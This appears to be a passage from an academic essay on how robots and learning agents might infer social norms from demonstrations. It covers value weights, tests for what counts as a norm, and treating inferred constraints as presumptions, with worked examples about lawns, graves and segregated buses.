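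In the paper's example, a route through the city scores -1.8 for efficiency and -2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores -2.1 and -1.2. If a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals -5.6 and the motorway -5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower. The researchers tested the method on simulated drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's, and on simulated firefighters who weighed professional good practice against saving lives at any risk.

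This could help identify reasons. If the values were "care for the grass" and "respect for the dead", experts could compare flying a drone over the lawn with walking across it. The drone would do well on the first value and perhaps badly on the second, which no recording of walkers would show. But the walkers' own choices might still not show which value motivated them, since taking the path satisfies both. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also note that correlated values complicate their road example.

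The method has two other limitations as a way to learn norms. First, it does not represent norms explicitly, so breaking one matters only through its effects, such as the chance of detection and punishment. Hart's objection to defining obligations by the risk of punishment applies here too. Second, the weights are the same in every situation. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* criticises a related system for ranking values in a fixed order, since a promise may outweigh someone's welfare in one situation but not another.

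### How far the additions go

The table applies the six tests for a norm to each addition, assuming that it works as intended.

| Test | Readable rules | Questions about priorities | Stated norms with learned conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures count as mistakes | Yes, once people adopt the rule | Partly: later conduct need not change the weights, but a departure only lowers a score | Yes |
| It supports criticism | Yes | No | Yes |
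| It reaches new cases | Where the vocabulary fits | Where the learned rewards apply | Where the stated conditions are clear |
| It admits the right exceptions | Only those in the examples | Yes, for the conflicts people were asked about | Partly: agents may exploit exceptions |
| It is connected to reasons | No | No | If people state the reasons |
| It is morally correct | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

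Scheutz and Little's learner downgrades an obligation to a permission as soon as it sees a demonstrator do something else, so a single shoplifter among the demonstrators could lead it to treat paying as optional. A readable rule becomes a standard only when people adopt it, deciding to keep it whatever the next recording shows. That decision makes sense only if they think the rule is a good one.

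Combining the additions would cover more of the tests. A college could read the learned rule, answer questions about emergencies and drones, and write down that the rule protects the graves. These steps don't guarantee that the rule is right, but each gives someone a chance to notice if it is wrong. By then, however, people would have supplied so much that the demonstrations would mainly have suggested which rules to discuss.

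### Constraints as presumptions

That suggests a more modest use for inferred constraints, as presumptions. In law, a court accepts a presumption until someone gives it sufficient grounds not to. A machine could similarly respect an inferred constraint by default, let anyone question it, and withdraw it if a proper search finds no good reason for it. G. K. Chesterton argued that a reformer who finds a fence across a road should not remove it until he knows why somebody put it there. This approach is less conservative, because the machine would also withdraw a constraint when nobody can find out why it exists.

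A simple calculation shows how long to respect an inferred constraint. Suppose a delivery robot infers that people keep off the lawn and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they have a good reason. A detour takes two minutes. If there is a reason, such as newly planted seedlings, and the robot crosses, the gardener would need 30 minutes to repair the damage. The robot should then keep off as long as the probability of a reason is above 2/30, or about 7 per cent. It asks the porter, who would know of such a reason about 90 per cent of the time. If he knows of none, the probability falls to about 9 per cent, so the robot should still take the detour. If the gardener, who is equally well informed, doesn't know of one either, it falls to about 1 per cent, and the robot may cross.

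This assumes that the two of them learned about the lawn separately and would not make up a reason. The robot's owners should ask for a reason that somebody could check, like the seedlings, rather than accept that lawns just aren't for walking on. The calculation also treats the possible harm as a number of minutes, which is reasonable for seedlings but not for graves. In an emergency there is no time to ask anyone, so the robot would need a separate, stated norm about helping people.

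The main practical drawback is needless caution. If the robot makes 20 trips a day and waits two weeks for an answer, keeping to the path takes it more than nine extra hours. It would also have other presumptions to ask about, and if it made mistakes as often as Oldenburg and Tan's learner did with five norms in force, roughly seven in ten of them would be pointless. Scheutz and Little's rule of forbidding whatever nobody did would produce many more. A presumption should therefore cover only things that people passed up to their own disadvantage, since otherwise their avoidance needs no explanation.

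Needless caution can also reinforce itself. If several robots keep off the lawn on the presumption that a norm forbids crossing it, a learner that watches them will become more confident that the norm exists, as happened among the simulated agents that converged on pointless rules. Designers can prevent this by excluding the robots' detours from the demonstrations, although students may copy the robots, and the students' detours would remain in the data.

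Preserving bad rules is a more serious problem. A machine that assigned seats on a segregated bus would send Black passengers to the back until somebody questioned the rule. Officials would then offer a reason, such as keeping order, and a machine that accepted any reason would never withdraw the rule. The delay would harm the passengers who had to stand but not the officials.

Two restrictions would reduce this harm. First, a presumption should limit only what the machine does itself, and never justify enforcing the rule on others. A robot that keeps off the lawn unnecessarily only loses time, whereas one that orders students off may be enforcing a norm that doesn't exist. Second, when a constraint applies to one group of people for another's benefit, the machine should not respect it by default, and its owners should first ask the people who bear the burden whether they accept the reason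 for it. This second restriction requires the designers to make a moral judgement in advance, and it fails if the learner's model does not record who belongs to which group. It would also delay some good rules, such as reserving seats for disabled passengers, even though most of the passengers who had to stand would accept the reason.
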